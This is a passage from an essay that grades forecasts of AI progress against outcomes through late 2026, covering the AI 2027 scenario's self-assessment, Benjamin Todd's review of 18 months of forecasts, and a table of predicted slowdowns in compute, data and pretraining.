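The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the tournament's error. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a later range of 70–90%. At 75%, a change the scenario expected to take nine months takes a year.

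The single figure combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. In the February grading, averaging categories gave 58–66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

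The score for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

Compute grew mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they stressed that they were very unsure. If they are right, AI kept improving at close to the predicted speed even though one of the expected inputs had stopped growing.

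The forecasters graded their own scenario, which they described as their most likely path, not their median. Events should be about as likely to run faster than a median forecast as slower. A most likely path can be earlier than the median, so they should have expected some of the shortfall from a 100% pace.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

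| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
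| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd traces his own misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady, a score takes about as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly without any change in the underlying trend.

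The sample is small, since only five of Todd's formal forecasts could be scored by then, and three of the outcomes fell within his stated range. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Many of the outcomes are also not independent tests, because they reflect the same acceleration, especially in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on economic growth and employment.

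Choosing different forecasts can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four all predicted too much progress, including AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But selecting for prominence favours extreme predictions, so the site's sample is evidence about famous claims. Todd's sample is better evidence of what forecasters expected when asked for a number.

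The scoring date can also matter. In a 2021 contest, superforecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of high-school competition problems by June 2022. The best published score stayed around 7% until one day before the deadline, when a paper reported 50%. If the forecast had been scored two days before the deadline, it would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Most of Todd's measures are also results, not inputs. They show that forecasters underestimated AI, but not whether the cause was compute, data or methods. Revenue is an exception because it helps pay for the next generation of chips.

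### Slowdowns that forecasters predicted

Late in 2024, many people concluded that pretraining had stalled. This was close to the truth for released models. Llama 3.1 405B, released in mid-2024, used only twice GPT-4's compute, whereas fourfold annual growth would have produced a run with six times GPT-4's compute. But the conclusion was wrong as a forecast of slower progress. Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, grew faster than before as developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Larger training runs also followed in 2025.

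It is hard to tell whether growth in the compute used for the largest training run has since slowed. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year after its release, which lowers the growth rate to 2.6-fold a year when measured to July 2026. The lower figure could reflect a real pause, or only that developers now disclose less.

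Some predictions were about the companies that buy the chips. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked this against the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, while revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 15% and 23%. The claim about growth was wrong, but the cash shortfalls of late 2026 leave open whether spending on AI will pay for itself.

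| Predicted slowdown | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs stay near their 2022 level | Costs rose at least tenfold by 2025 | Refuted |
| High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Developers learned to use more of the web | Refuted for that date |
| AI progress passes its turning point in June 2025 | Time horizons grew faster afterwards | Refuted |
| Progress slows because pretraining has stalled | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over | One input slowed, another replaced it |
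| Longer construction times slow growth in compute | Spending sped up in 2026 | Early version wrong, later one open |
| The boost from expanding reinforcement learning ends in 2026 or 2027 | No sign of it by November 2026 | Not yet due |
| Training runs stop getting longer around 2027 | Too early to tell | Not yet due |
| Spending on training systems levels off after 2028 | Too early to tell | Not yet due |

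A forecaster should not count the last three as further cases in which the doubters were wrong. A forecaster who predicted the pretraining slowdown should claim a success only if the original prediction was about pretraining rather than AI progress as a whole.

### Why survival is weak evidence against a known limit

It is reasonable to dismiss a new prediction if it resembles the ones that failed. Most of those assumed that a quantity would stay near its present level, or named a possible limit without calculating when it would take effect. The trend's survival is much weaker evidence against a limit with a known cause and a calculated date. A long-running trend can still stop, as the airspeed record did after rising through several generations of engine.

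Some of the growth that proved the early doubters wrong also came from sources that will run out, such as longer training runs and chip production diverted from other products. Each year of growth from these sources leaves less for later years, so a trend can look most reliable shortly before it slows.

Estimates of these limits can also be wrong, and a forecaster can say in advance what evidence would show that. For example, if chip production for AI keeps more than doubling every year well after 2030, then either manufacturers had more capacity to divert to AI chips than current estimates suggest, or they learned to build new capacity faster. If growth slows at about that time, then the failure of the 2022 forecasts was no reason to expect it to continue.
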